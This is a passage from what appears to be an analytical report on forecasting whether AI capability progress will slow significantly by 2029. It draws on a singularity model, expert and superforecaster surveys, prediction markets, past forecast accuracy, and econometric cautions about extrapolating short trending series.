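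A singularity therefore requires both kinds of improvement to pay for themselves. Whenever cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency has to at least double, and so does the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a ratio that must be greater than 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research input

capability returns = (k × s × growth of time horizon) / ((1 − σ) × growth of research input)

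In the second formula, k describes how research work is spread over short and long tasks (unrelated to the k in the slowdown threshold), s is the share of time-horizon growth that comes from better software, and σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. At the central value of k, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work that only humans can do.

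The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency returns and about 3.5 for capability returns, so efficiency only just passes. Tadepalli then randomly sampled all six inputs 200,000 times.

| Conditions met | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both (software-only singularity) | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty. Learning its true rate would remove 45% of the variance in the outcome, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. No singularity occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of this rate differ by more than a factor of ten. The lowest, which counts only improvements that don't depend on the scale of training, implies that AI becomes about 1.1 times as efficient each year. The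 highest, based on the falling price of running open models, implies 3.2 times.

Tadepalli drew the six inputs independently because the estimates come from unrelated data. This is reasonable for measurement errors, but a forecast would also need to account for possible future links between the quantities themselves. For instance, a funding shock could reduce hiring and slow efficiency progress at the same time.

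Tadepalli describes the 49% as a share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, not as the probability of a singularity, and says that such noisy, historical data can't support a precise probability. The model leaves out compute for experiments, which could be one of the main bottlenecks. It also leaves out AI that chooses research directions better than the best humans, which is central to the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

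The other 51% is an even worse estimate of the probability of a slowdown, because the model holds compute and staff fixed. In those draws, AI research can't accelerate indefinitely on its own, but if companies keep buying chips and hiring people, the growing inputs can sustain steady progress even when the returns are below 1. A future in which the baseline trend continues until 2029, with no singularity, is therefore consistent with the 51%.

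The 51% counts draws equally whether the shortfall is small or large, but the size of the shortfall affects how quickly growth slows. In the long run, each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies the growth rate of AI technology by 2^(r − 1), where r is the lower of the two returns. If r is 0.9, the growth rate falls by about 7% with each doubling and takes ten doublings to halve. If r is 0.44, the low end of Tadepalli's 95% interval, it halves in fewer than two doublings.

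The 49% of draws with a singularity do not rule out a slowdown by 2029. Tadepalli's condition describes what eventually happens as AI technology keeps improving, without specifying when. Progress could fall below half its trend for three years and accelerate afterwards.

To forecast a slowdown from this kind of result, one would have to let compute and staff vary, set a forecast period and count the shortfalls. A rougher method is to estimate the chance that a software-only singularity begins early enough to keep progress on trend. If that chance were, for illustration, 20% and the 31% from the combined example applied otherwise, the slowdown probability would be about 25%. The 40% chance that capability stays on trend regardless of compute already covers some of the same futures, so applying both discounts in full would count those futures twice.

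## Judgments by experts, forecasters and prediction markets

Forecasters can also ask people directly for the probability of a slowdown, instead of using a simulation to derive it from judgments about the drivers of progress. Surveys and prediction markets have put the chance of slow progress anywhere from about 5% to 45%, partly because their questions cover different events.

### Surveys of progress by 2030

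The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year project that surveys computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers every month. The institute also surveys the public and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts). In 2025 it described three scenarios for 2030 and asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress "as best matching the general level of AI progress". According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the average expert expected 28% of panelists to choose slow and 23% to choose rapid.

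*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that these figures are forecasts of how the panel will vote in 2030, although the institute first reported them as probabilities. Suppose a forecaster is certain that AI in 2030 will be halfway between the slow and moderate scenarios, and expects the panel to split evenly between them. That forecaster should answer 50% for slow, despite having no doubt about what AI will be able to do. However, this wording lets the institute score the answers in 2030 by polling the panel.

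Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked respondents how likely it was that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match for AI in 2030 (*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026).

| Group | Respondents | Average probability of slow progress | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 38.6% | 17–60% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 52 | About 38% | 17–60% |
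| Superforecasters | 38 | 45.0% | 30–66% |
| General public | 401 | 40.8% | 20–60% |

(The figure for AI experts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), which gives them a combined 62% for moderate or rapid progress.)

Forecasts vary far more within each group than between groups. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of slow progress at about 17% or less, and another quarter put it at 60% or more. The experts are also self-selected, since only 147 of the 4,866 Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The researchers reweighted the economists by experience and continent, but that can't correct for other differences between those who answered and those who didn't.

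### Slow progress and slowing progress

In the slow scenario for 2030, AI can do half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, write literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, and unload dishwashers in some homes. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenario describes a level of capability, while a significant slowdown is a fall in the rate of improvement, so either can happen without the other.

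For example, software ability could stay on trend until 2030 while robots still struggled with dishes, and a panel might call that slow progress overall. The reverse is possible too. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days. If we treat that as an 80% time horizon of 40 hours, it is only 3.7 doublings above the 3.1 hours that METR measured for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026. By the end of 2030, the seven-month trend would produce 8 doublings and the 131-day trend 13. A world that only just matched the moderate scenario in software would therefore have gone through a significant slowdown on either baseline. (This comparison is rough. Freelance jobs are messier than METR's tasks, and "almost all" could mean more than 80%.)

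Researchers can ask forecasters directly about the rate of AI progress. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers by 2027. Replacing "more than three times as fast" with "less than half as fast" would adapt the question to a slowdown.

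Some of LEAP's other answers imply a probability of a slowdown, although respondents were not asked for one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 about METR's 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey began.

| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median date for 8 hours |
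|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| General public | 3 hours | 2037 |

Going from 3.4 hours to 8 requires 1.2 doublings. Starting at the end of 2026, that would take about nine months on METR's long-run trend of one doubling every seven months, or 17 months at half that pace, reaching 8 hours in mid-2028. The median expert gave only a 50% chance of reaching 8 hours by 2030. Taken at face value, these forecasts imply that experts thought progress after 2026 would more likely than not fall below half of METR's trend. The superforecasters' forecasts imply a roughly even chance of this.

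I doubt that many respondents meant this. The two medians may come from different people, and someone who names a year for a distant milestone may not check the growth rate it implies. The near-term answers are also out of date. METR published its 3.1-hour result for the Mythos preview three days before the survey closed.

### Pooling the answers

The method used to combine forecasts most affects the tails, and a slowdown is a tail event. Karger and colleagues asked each person for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of their forecasts for economic outcomes. Their main method takes the median of each percentile across people, partly because evidence suggests it may be more accurate. They also fitted a distribution to each person's answers and averaged the distributions, which preserves the disagreement between people.

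Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. Such disagreement can make a slowdown much more likely in an averaged forecast than in a typical individual one. Suppose, hypothetically, that each forecaster's uncertainty about the three-year gain in capability has a standard deviation of 1.27 doublings, and that the forecasters' central estimates are spread around 6 doublings with the same standard deviation. The typical forecaster then gives a 0.9% chance of gaining fewer than 3 doublings. Averaging the forecasters' distributions doubles the variance and raises that chance to 5%.

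The 5% is the better estimate if we don't know which forecasters are right. But it depends mainly on the pessimists' forecasts, so a few careless answers can change it considerably.

Karger and colleagues paid experts $100 an hour and gave prizes for the best-explained forecasts, not the most accurate ones. Although it will be years before anyone can score a forecast for 2030, this arrangement gave respondents little financial reason to get the probability itself right.

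### Prediction markets

A prediction market pays traders for accuracy. A share in an outcome pays one unit if the outcome happens, so someone who thinks it has a 20% chance expects to profit by buying at any price below 0.20. All but one of the markets below were on Manifold, where people trade with play money.

The clearest market is Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, which calculates the doubling time from the line that best fits record-setting models. In March 2026, its 63 traders gave a 5% chance that the doubling time would be more than 7 months and an 11% chance that it would be 6 months or more. If progress slowed to half its pace since 2023, the doubling time would be 8.6 months, so the traders gave at most a 5% chance of a significant slowdown relative to that pace. Relative to the faster pace since 2024, they gave about a 12% chance.

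Manifold's market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* had 24 traders, who in March gave a 6% chance to a top score below 160. The record was 154 in December 2025, according to another Manifold page, so progress at half the trend of 14 points a year would have raised it to 161 by the end of 2026. If the probability traders gave to the next score range is spread evenly across it, the chance of a top score below 161 was about 8%. Epoch AI has since listed a score of 173, which is in the range traders thought most likely.

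Market prices a few months earlier implied a higher chance of a slowdown. In December 2025, 26 traders in Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* gave a 16% chance of a result under 6 hours, which would mean a doubling time of about nine months or longer. February prices in Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* imply an 18% chance that the year's gain will be less than half of what the 2023–2025 pace would produce, assuming a starting point of 5 hours, and a 28% chance assuming 6 hours. Both starting points are defensible because METR's estimates for the leading models of late 2025 were in that range.

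Older questions used vaguer definitions. Manifold's *By EOY 2026, will it seem as if deep learning hit a wall* defined the wall as progress in underlying capabilities having "slowed greatly compared to the pace of 2021-2023", and Zvi Mowshowitz was to judge the consensus. The market stood at 23% in September 2024, and some of its 164 traders debated whether steady but slower improvement would count. Metaculus' *Will AI capabilities plateau with the next generation* covered three companies' next models. In January 2025 the forecasts were 20% for Claude 4 Opus, 18% for Gemini 2 Ultra and 9% for GPT-5.

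Traders can disagree about the answer to a question even when it has a numerical rule. Manifold's *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time* was a market on whether the doubling time would exceed six months for at least four months before 2026. One trader calculated a doubling time of 6.5 months between o3 and GPT-5 and thought the answer was yes. Another replied that o3 was above the trend line, which made later growth look slow.

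### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The forecasts that were too optimistic came mostly from company leaders, and what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

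| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
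| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open math problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |

Todd chose these questions mostly from predictions he had made and surveys he had joined, so they are not a random sample. Two of the six measure business success or adoption, which can grow quickly without any change in the pace of capability progress. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

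A larger scoring exercise, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, found smaller errors. It covers 421 people, mostly early in their AI careers, half of whom expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were nearly exact on FrontierMath (40% forecast, 40.7% actual) and on a test of machine learning research (1.1 forecast, 1.13 actual). They were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. The median forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. So people who already expected fast progress predicted the 2025 benchmarks fairly well, with errors in both directions.

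A few forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting a time horizon of 8 hours by then. GPT-5's was a little over 2 hours. Greenblatt concluded that AI able to do nearly all human work was much less likely to arrive before 2029 than he had thought. Six months later, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so a forecaster who had also lowered the expected pace of progress would have done so just before it sped up.

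### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* made unusually specific predictions, and Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the ones for 2025. They compared how fast each quantity had moved with the scenario and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they revised this to about 75% using newer data. Todd estimates that overall progress so far has been at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

Part of the range comes from how the predictions are averaged. Grouping the predictions into categories gives 58–66%, while counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo consider the grouped figures more informative.

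The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, more than the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the group's published graph, which contained an error.

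The 65% compares actual progress with *AI 2027*, a scenario that was faster than most forecasts, rather than with AI's past pace. It therefore does not mean that AI slowed down by a quarter or a third. In 2025, AI fell behind the scenario even though METR's time horizon grew faster than its long-run trend.

### How much past errors should change the estimate

Forecasters who underestimate AI progress often do so because they expect it to return to an older, slower pace, so their errors bear directly on slowdown probabilities. In early 2025, Todd couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last and often forecast a value halfway between it and the older trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* used similar reasoning for its 24-hour forecast. It started from the long-run trend, which implied just under 20 hours, and raised that figure because the pace might have increased.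 Even Kokotajlo and Lifland, who are known for expecting fast progress, shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

A forecast halfway between two trends can be reasonable and still turn out wrong, and a single cause can make many such forecasts wrong together. Reasoning models and their training methods raised scores in math, coding and long tasks at once, and the better products brought in revenue. The rows in Todd's table are therefore closer to one observation than to six independent ones.

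The difference is large, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose there is a 50% chance that forecasters have a lasting bias toward predicting slow progress. If they have this bias, progress beats their forecasts in 80% of periods and the right probability of a slowdown is 10%. If they don't, the figures are 50% and 20%.

| Evidence | Probability of bias | Probability of a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
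| None | 50% | 15% |
| One fast period | 62% | 14% |
| Two independent fast periods | 72% | 13% |
| Ten independent fast periods | 99% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* provides some evidence from an earlier period. It scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022, on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, and both groups underestimated AI progress. This makes a lasting bias toward underestimating progress more likely, but both periods fall within the same AI boom, so the record supports lowering the estimated probability of a slowdown by a few points at most.

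The markets' record is harder to use. Traders had priced a best result under 6 hours by August at 16%, and METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ruled it out. But about five in six outcomes that well-calibrated traders price at 16% should fail to happen, so this result is weak evidence about their accuracy.

### Events that fitted models leave out

A trend fitted to 2019–2026 doesn't reflect the effects of a war over Taiwan, a legal limit on training or a collapse in AI investment, because none of these happened in those years. People can consider such events when they make forecasts, and many do. Economists in Karger and colleagues' survey cited global conflict, trade wars, political instability and shortages of chips and energy as limits on economic growth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some LEAP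 panelists raised the possibility of a bubble in company valuations and data centers.

Traders in Manifold's *If the progress of AI experiences a slowdown before 2030* bet on what the cause might be. An undated set of prices gives 81% to diminishing algorithmic advances, 72% to strict regulation, 59% to hardware limits, 57% to a shortage of data and 49% to major supply chain disruptions. The prices add up to more than 100% because several causes can be true at once. They are also conditional on a slowdown. If a slowdown had a 20% chance, the 72% would mean about a 14% chance of a slowdown in which strict regulation played a part. The exact prices deserve little weight because the market had only 34 traders and used play money.

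Superforecasters may be better at predicting events that could slow AI progress, such as a war that stops chip exports, than at predicting scores on benchmarks such as FrontierMath, because they earned their reputation on geopolitical questions. A forecaster could therefore use their probability of a war or a training ban, then estimate how much that event would reduce capability growth with a model of the drivers of AI progress.

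A superforecaster's 45% probability of slow progress may already include some chance of war or regulation, and other people cannot tell how much. Adding a separate probability for a deliberate slowdown would then count some of the same risk twice and overstate the total. Survey designers can avoid this by also asking forecasters for the probability of a slowdown if no war, legal limit or financial crash occurs. This second figure is the one to compare with a fitted trend.

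## Whether fitted relations last over long periods

Every fitted trend or driver model assumes that a relation estimated on a few years of data will hold for the whole forecast period. METR's time-horizon record begins in 2019. The ECI's current pace began in September 2024, so a forecast to December 2029 covers more time than that pace has lasted. Economists have worked on this problem for decades because their records are also short and most of their series also trend.

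### High correlations between unrelated series

When two quantities both grow, a regression of one on the other usually fits well, even if neither affects the other. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, demonstrated a version of this with random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. They generated pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long, and regressed one on the other. A standard test at the 5% level should be significant for about 5 of 100 such pairs, but it was significant for about three-quarters of them.

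They then repeated the exercise with more predictors, using both the levels of the series and the changes from one step to the next. R² is the share of variation the regression explains, adjusted here for the number of predictors, so it can fall slightly below zero.

| Unrelated predictors | False findings, levels | Average R², levels | False findings, changes | Average R², changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
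| 1 | 76% | 0.26 | 8% | 0.004 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.46 | 2% | −0.007 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.59 | 6% | 0.012 |

The standard test fails because it assumes that each error is independent of the last. If a random walk is far above the fitted line at one step, it will probably be far above it at the next, so 50 observations contain much less information than the test assumes. A larger sample makes the problem worse, as Giles (2015) explains in *Illustrating Spurious Regressions*.

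Unlike these random walks, AI's time series drift upward, which raises R² much further. If two unrelated quantities each double twice a year on average, with yearly surprises of 0.6 doublings, a regression of one on the other after six years typically has an R² of about 0.98. A plot of time horizon against compute would therefore look convincing even if compute had no effect.

Using changes instead of levels removes most of the false findings. Granger and Newbold cite a regression of British consumption on the money stock and one category of spending for 1947 to 1962. The adjusted R² was 0.99 in levels and −0.03 in changes. They recommend comparing both versions and warn that using changes does not solve every case.

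For AI, the test in changes is whether time horizon grew unusually fast when compute did. There is barely enough public data to run it. Costa audited 62 AI systems released up to August 2026 and found only seven with both a training-compute estimate and a METR time horizon, which give six changes. With six changes, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and the test would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only about one time in six. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 29 changes.

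Which figures are missing also depends on whether a system is open-weight or closed. All 35 open-weight systems in Costa's sample have a compute estimate, but none has a METR time horizon. Of the closed systems, 26 have a time horizon, but most have no compute estimate, including all those released in 2026. The seven systems with both figures are therefore a poor guide to the rest, especially the newest models. Costa notes that the sample is not a complete list of releases and that companies may have much better private data.

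Whitfill and colleagues' comparison of Llama and Qwen models is more valuable than its size suggests, because a common upward trend over time can't explain the result.

### When trending series do belong together

Some trending series really are linked, and Engle and Granger (1987), in *Co-Integration and Error Correction*, gave the link an exact definition. Their simplest case starts with two series, x and y, whose levels wander without returning to any fixed value, while their changes have a constant average and spread. The two are cointegrated if there is a constant a for which the gap

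z = x − a × y

does not wander. A shock to x or y alone lasts forever, but a shock to the gap fades, because some force pulls the two series back together. In an error-correction model, each period's change removes part of the previous period's gap.

Engle and Granger found that consumption and income are cointegrated, as are short- and long-term interest rates, but wages and prices are not. Of the four measures of money and liquid assets they tested, only M2 was cointegrated with national output. Whether a relation holds in AI could also depend on the measure chosen, since "compute" may mean the compute for one training run, a company's research compute or all the chips in the world.

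In the compute model, x is the logarithm of time horizon, y is the logarithm of compute, and a is about 0.89. If x and y are cointegrated, slower compute growth must eventually slow the growth of time horizon. If they are not, the gap can drift without limit, and the past ratio between their growth rates is little help in forecasting the next three years.

To test for cointegration, a forecaster needs to see the gap open and close many times. The table shows roughly how much monthly data is needed for an average test result to reach the usual 5% threshold.

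| Time for half the gap to close | Years of data needed |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 8 |
| 6 months | 17 |
| 1 year | 33 |

Recording the series more often barely shortens the period needed, because neighboring months are so alike that they add little information. In the last row, yearly observations would require about 35 years, compared with 33 for monthly observations.

If experimental compute quadruples each year and λ = 1, the value invented earlier, half the gap in the compute model closes in about six months. A cointegration test would then need a record about 17 years long, and METR's covers less than eight. Failing to find cointegration in today's data would therefore be weak evidence against the compute model.

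A forecaster who models only the changes in two series can also go wrong. If the series are cointegrated, the model leaves out their tendency to return to a long-run relation. Granger (2018), in *Spurious Regressions*, says that an error-correction model solves the problem in some cases. An AI forecaster has to decide mostly from theory and controlled experiments whether this is one of those cases.

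### Prediction intervals for the long run

In *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, Müller and Watson (2016) measure a forecast's length relative to the available record, so a three-year forecast can be long if the record is short. In their standard case, they use 65 years of data to forecast average growth over the next 32 years, a ratio of about 0.5. The table applies the same measure to a three-year AI forecast made in December 2026.

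| Start of the AI record | Length | Ratio for a three-year forecast | Equivalent forecast from 65 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019, GPT-2 | 7.8 years | 0.4 | 25 years |
| March 2023, GPT-4 | 3.75 years | 0.8 | 52 years |
| September 2024, reasoning models | 2.25 years | 1.3 | 87 years |

Projecting the current pace of AI progress to the end of 2029 is therefore like using American growth since the 1960s to forecast growth into the 2110s.

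Müller and Watson's method keeps only the slow movements in a series and discards short-term noise. It allows the average growth rate to drift over time. Since nobody knows by how much, it first averages over many possibilities to get a Bayesian interval. A second step produces what they call a robust interval by widening the first until it would contain the outcome at the stated rate under every possibility they consider.

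The test of the intervals used daily financial data, which allow many more long-run forecasts than economic growth data do. Each forecast used 260 days of data to predict the average over the next 130. The table shows how often the outcome fell within a 90% interval.

| Series | Interval assuming a constant average | Bayesian interval | Robust interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock returns | 88% | 92% | 93% |
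| Squared stock returns (volatility) | 69% | 84% | 88% |
| Interest rate on 3-month Treasury bills | 24% | 73% | 85% |

Forecasts that assume a constant average work well for stock returns, which vary around nearly the same value from year to year, but fail badly for interest rates, which drift over time. The rate of AI progress has changed at least once, from about 6 ECI points a year to 14, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that it behaves like stock returns.

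The random walk with drift that Farmer and Lafond tested assumes a constant average too, which is why it made a large shortfall so unlikely over ten years. To relax that assumption, let the drift change each year by a random amount with standard deviation q. Over t years, this adds

q² × t(t + 1)(2t + 1) / 6

to the variance of the gain. The extra term grows roughly with the cube of t, because a change in pace in the first year affects every later year. The next table applies this to the earlier invented case of 2 doublings a year, with yearly surprises of 0.6 doublings and a drift estimated from six years of data.

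| Yearly change in the drift (q) | Chance of a significant slowdown over 1 year | Over 3 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 0.9% | 0.06% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 4% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 9% | 17% |

If the drift can change, extending a long forecast by another year does not always make it safer. Even q = 0.5 may be too low. The ECI's pace changed by about 1.6 doublings a year, and one change of that size in under four years corresponds to a q of about 0.8, though this estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single event.

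Even robust intervals can miss the outcome more often than they should. Müller and Watson simulated series with sudden breaks like those in American data since the Second World War. In the worst case, a robust 90% interval contained the outcome 79% of the time. They add that a large enough break after the forecast date can make any method fail.

A break can also make an interval too wide. A constant-average method applied to the turbulent years 1901 to 1946 would have given a 67% interval of 0.1% to 3.7% for average yearly American economic growth per person over the next 46 years. Actual growth averaged 2.1%, and the economy had become so much calmer that a far narrower interval would have been enough.

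*An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2023) reports more encouraging results, using about a century of data from 23 countries to check forecasts up to 50 years ahead. For growth, inflation and labor productivity, several models' 68% intervals contained the outcome about 68% of the time in the median country, but the rate varied considerably between countries. AI has only one history, so a method that is right on average can still fail for AI.

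### A driver relation that failed

Computer chips provide a clear case of a driver that kept growing after its link to performance broke. For decades, each new generation of chips had transistors that were smaller, more numerous and faster. Robert Dennard had explained the pattern in 1974, and engineers call it Dennard scaling. A lecture from UMSL, the University of Missouri–St. Louis, gives the formula behind it:

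power = α × C × F × V²

where α is the share of time a transistor spends switching, C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), F is the clock frequency, and V is the voltage. If every dimension of a transistor shrinks to 0.7 of its old size, twice as many fit on the same chip. Dennard observed that voltage could shrink in proportion. The first column of numbers in the table shows what then happens in one generation, and the other two show what happens when voltage stays the same.

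| Change in one generation | Voltage falls | Voltage fixed, clock still speeds up | Voltage and clock both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage | × 0.7 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Clock frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Transistors per chip | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Power of the whole chip | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

As long as voltage kept falling, a chip could have twice the transistors and a faster clock without using more power. According to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), two physical limits ended this. Engineers found it hard to reduce the voltage below about 1 volt, and the insulating layer inside each transistor leaked too much current once it was less than seven atoms thick. Once voltage stopped falling, raising the clock speed further would have made chips hotter.

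Shape of Code dates the end of rising clock speeds to 2007. A Wikipedia passage that jpluimers (2025) quotes in *Dennard scaling* puts the breakdown of Dennard scaling between 2005 and 2007. According to the passage, clock speeds have stayed at about 4 gigahertz and processor power at about 100 watts since 2005. Transistor counts were still growing in 2016.

A forecaster in 2005 could have fitted clock speed to transistor count, a relation that had held for decades and had a good physical theory behind it. Assuming that the count would double every two years, the forecaster would have predicted clock speeds above 20 gigahertz by 2015. Transistor counts did grow at about that rate, but the predicted clock speed would have been too high by a factor of five.

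Warning signs appeared outside the fitted relation. Under Dennard's rule, the power a chip uses per unit of area should stay constant, but the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) reports that it had been rising for years, even while voltage was falling. Clock speeds had stayed on trend partly because chips used more power, and power use couldn't keep rising indefinitely. In AI, a similar warning would be capability staying on trend only because companies were devoting a rising share of their compute or money to it.

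Whether this was a significant slowdown depends on the measure. Clock speed stalled, but chips kept improving overall, though more gradually. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) describes how limits on power pushed the industry toward parallel processing, in which several processors work at once. AI forecasters have to allow both that compute may keep growing while its effect on capability weakens and that developers may find another way to use it.

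### A backtest of benchmark forecasts

Few AI forecasting methods have been tested on withheld data. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six of them in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, using 38 language models and six benchmarks. Two methods predict a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or training compute. The other four use the date or compute to predict a general measure of capability, then convert that measure into a benchmark score with an S-curve.

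The two general measures were Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer, and PC-1, the single number that best summarizes a model's scores across benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues divided the models into four groups by release date and predicted each later group from all the groups before it. The table gives the typical error (root mean square error) for frontier models, in percentage points.

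| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method used only the release date and ignored compute. Compute may still matter, since the date reflects growth in compute along with better algorithms. But a model based on drivers such as compute can forecast worse than a simple time trend while those drivers are all growing steadily. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence about longer forecasts.

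A forecast made in February 2025 used release dates and Elo to predict January 2026 scores on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real software. The predicted scores were 54% for models in a simple setup and 87% for the best available setup. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, scored about 81%. The forecast for the best setup was therefore about six points too high, which is less than the method's typical error in the backtest.

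It is more surprising that the forecast was too high, because Pimpale and colleagues had warned that it might be too low. They had fitted it mostly to models from before reasoning training. When they wrote, the best public setup using Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62%, so the rise to 81% was about three-quarters of the gain they predicted. Yet METR's time horizon grew faster than its long-run trend in 2025. Someone who measured capability only by SWE-bench Verified would have concluded that progress was slower than expected that year, when other measures showed the opposite.

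A ceiling on test scores could explain part of this. The method assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. If, hypothetically, a tenth of the tasks were faulty and no model could pass them, the maximum score would be 90%, and a score of 81% would already be nine-tenths of it.

The forecast intervals were very wide for more distant targets. On RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research, the best guess for matching human experts was December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. The intervals for all three forecast benchmarks extended further after the best guess than before it, so a forecaster who reported only the best guess would leave out most of the information about a slowdown.

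### How a test can create or hide a slowdown

Benchmark scores rise more slowly near their ceiling, even when the AI improves at a constant rate. If a model starts at 50% and its ability rises by one unit a year on the logistic scale, its score goes to 73%, 88%, 95% and then 98%. It gains 23 points in the first year but only 7 in the third.

Benchmark developers respond by writing harder tests, but this can change the measured trend. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, each doubling of time horizon on the old set corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, according to Costa. That figure is the slope (1.206) of a line fitted to seven systems, and leaving out any one of them gives a slope between 1.13 and 1.28.

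If the slope is above 1, a forecaster who measures the baseline on the old tasks and later progress on the new ones can miss a slowdown. The table shows the pace this forecaster would record, using Costa's central estimate and the ends of its 95% interval.

| True pace, as a share of baseline | Recorded pace at slope 1.02 | At slope 1.21 | At slope 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | 72% | 83% |
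| 50% | 51% | 60% | 70% |
| 40% | 41% | 48% | 56% |

At k = 0.5, whether a drop to 40% of the old pace counts as a significant slowdown depends on a slope estimated from only seven systems. The error would go the other way if the later tasks showed fewer doublings than the earlier ones. Forecasters can avoid this problem only if they recalculate their baseline with METR's re-estimates of older models on the new tasks. The November 2026 revision requires a new comparison.

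Time horizons can misstate the pace of progress even when the set of tasks stays the same, because a doubling can represent a larger gain at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian allowed for the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes and got substantially different time horizons for six AIs in the range of 2 to 15 minutes, some of them outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. Their models also predicted results on tasks withheld from the fit more accurately than the usual straight-line method, by all 12 of their measures.

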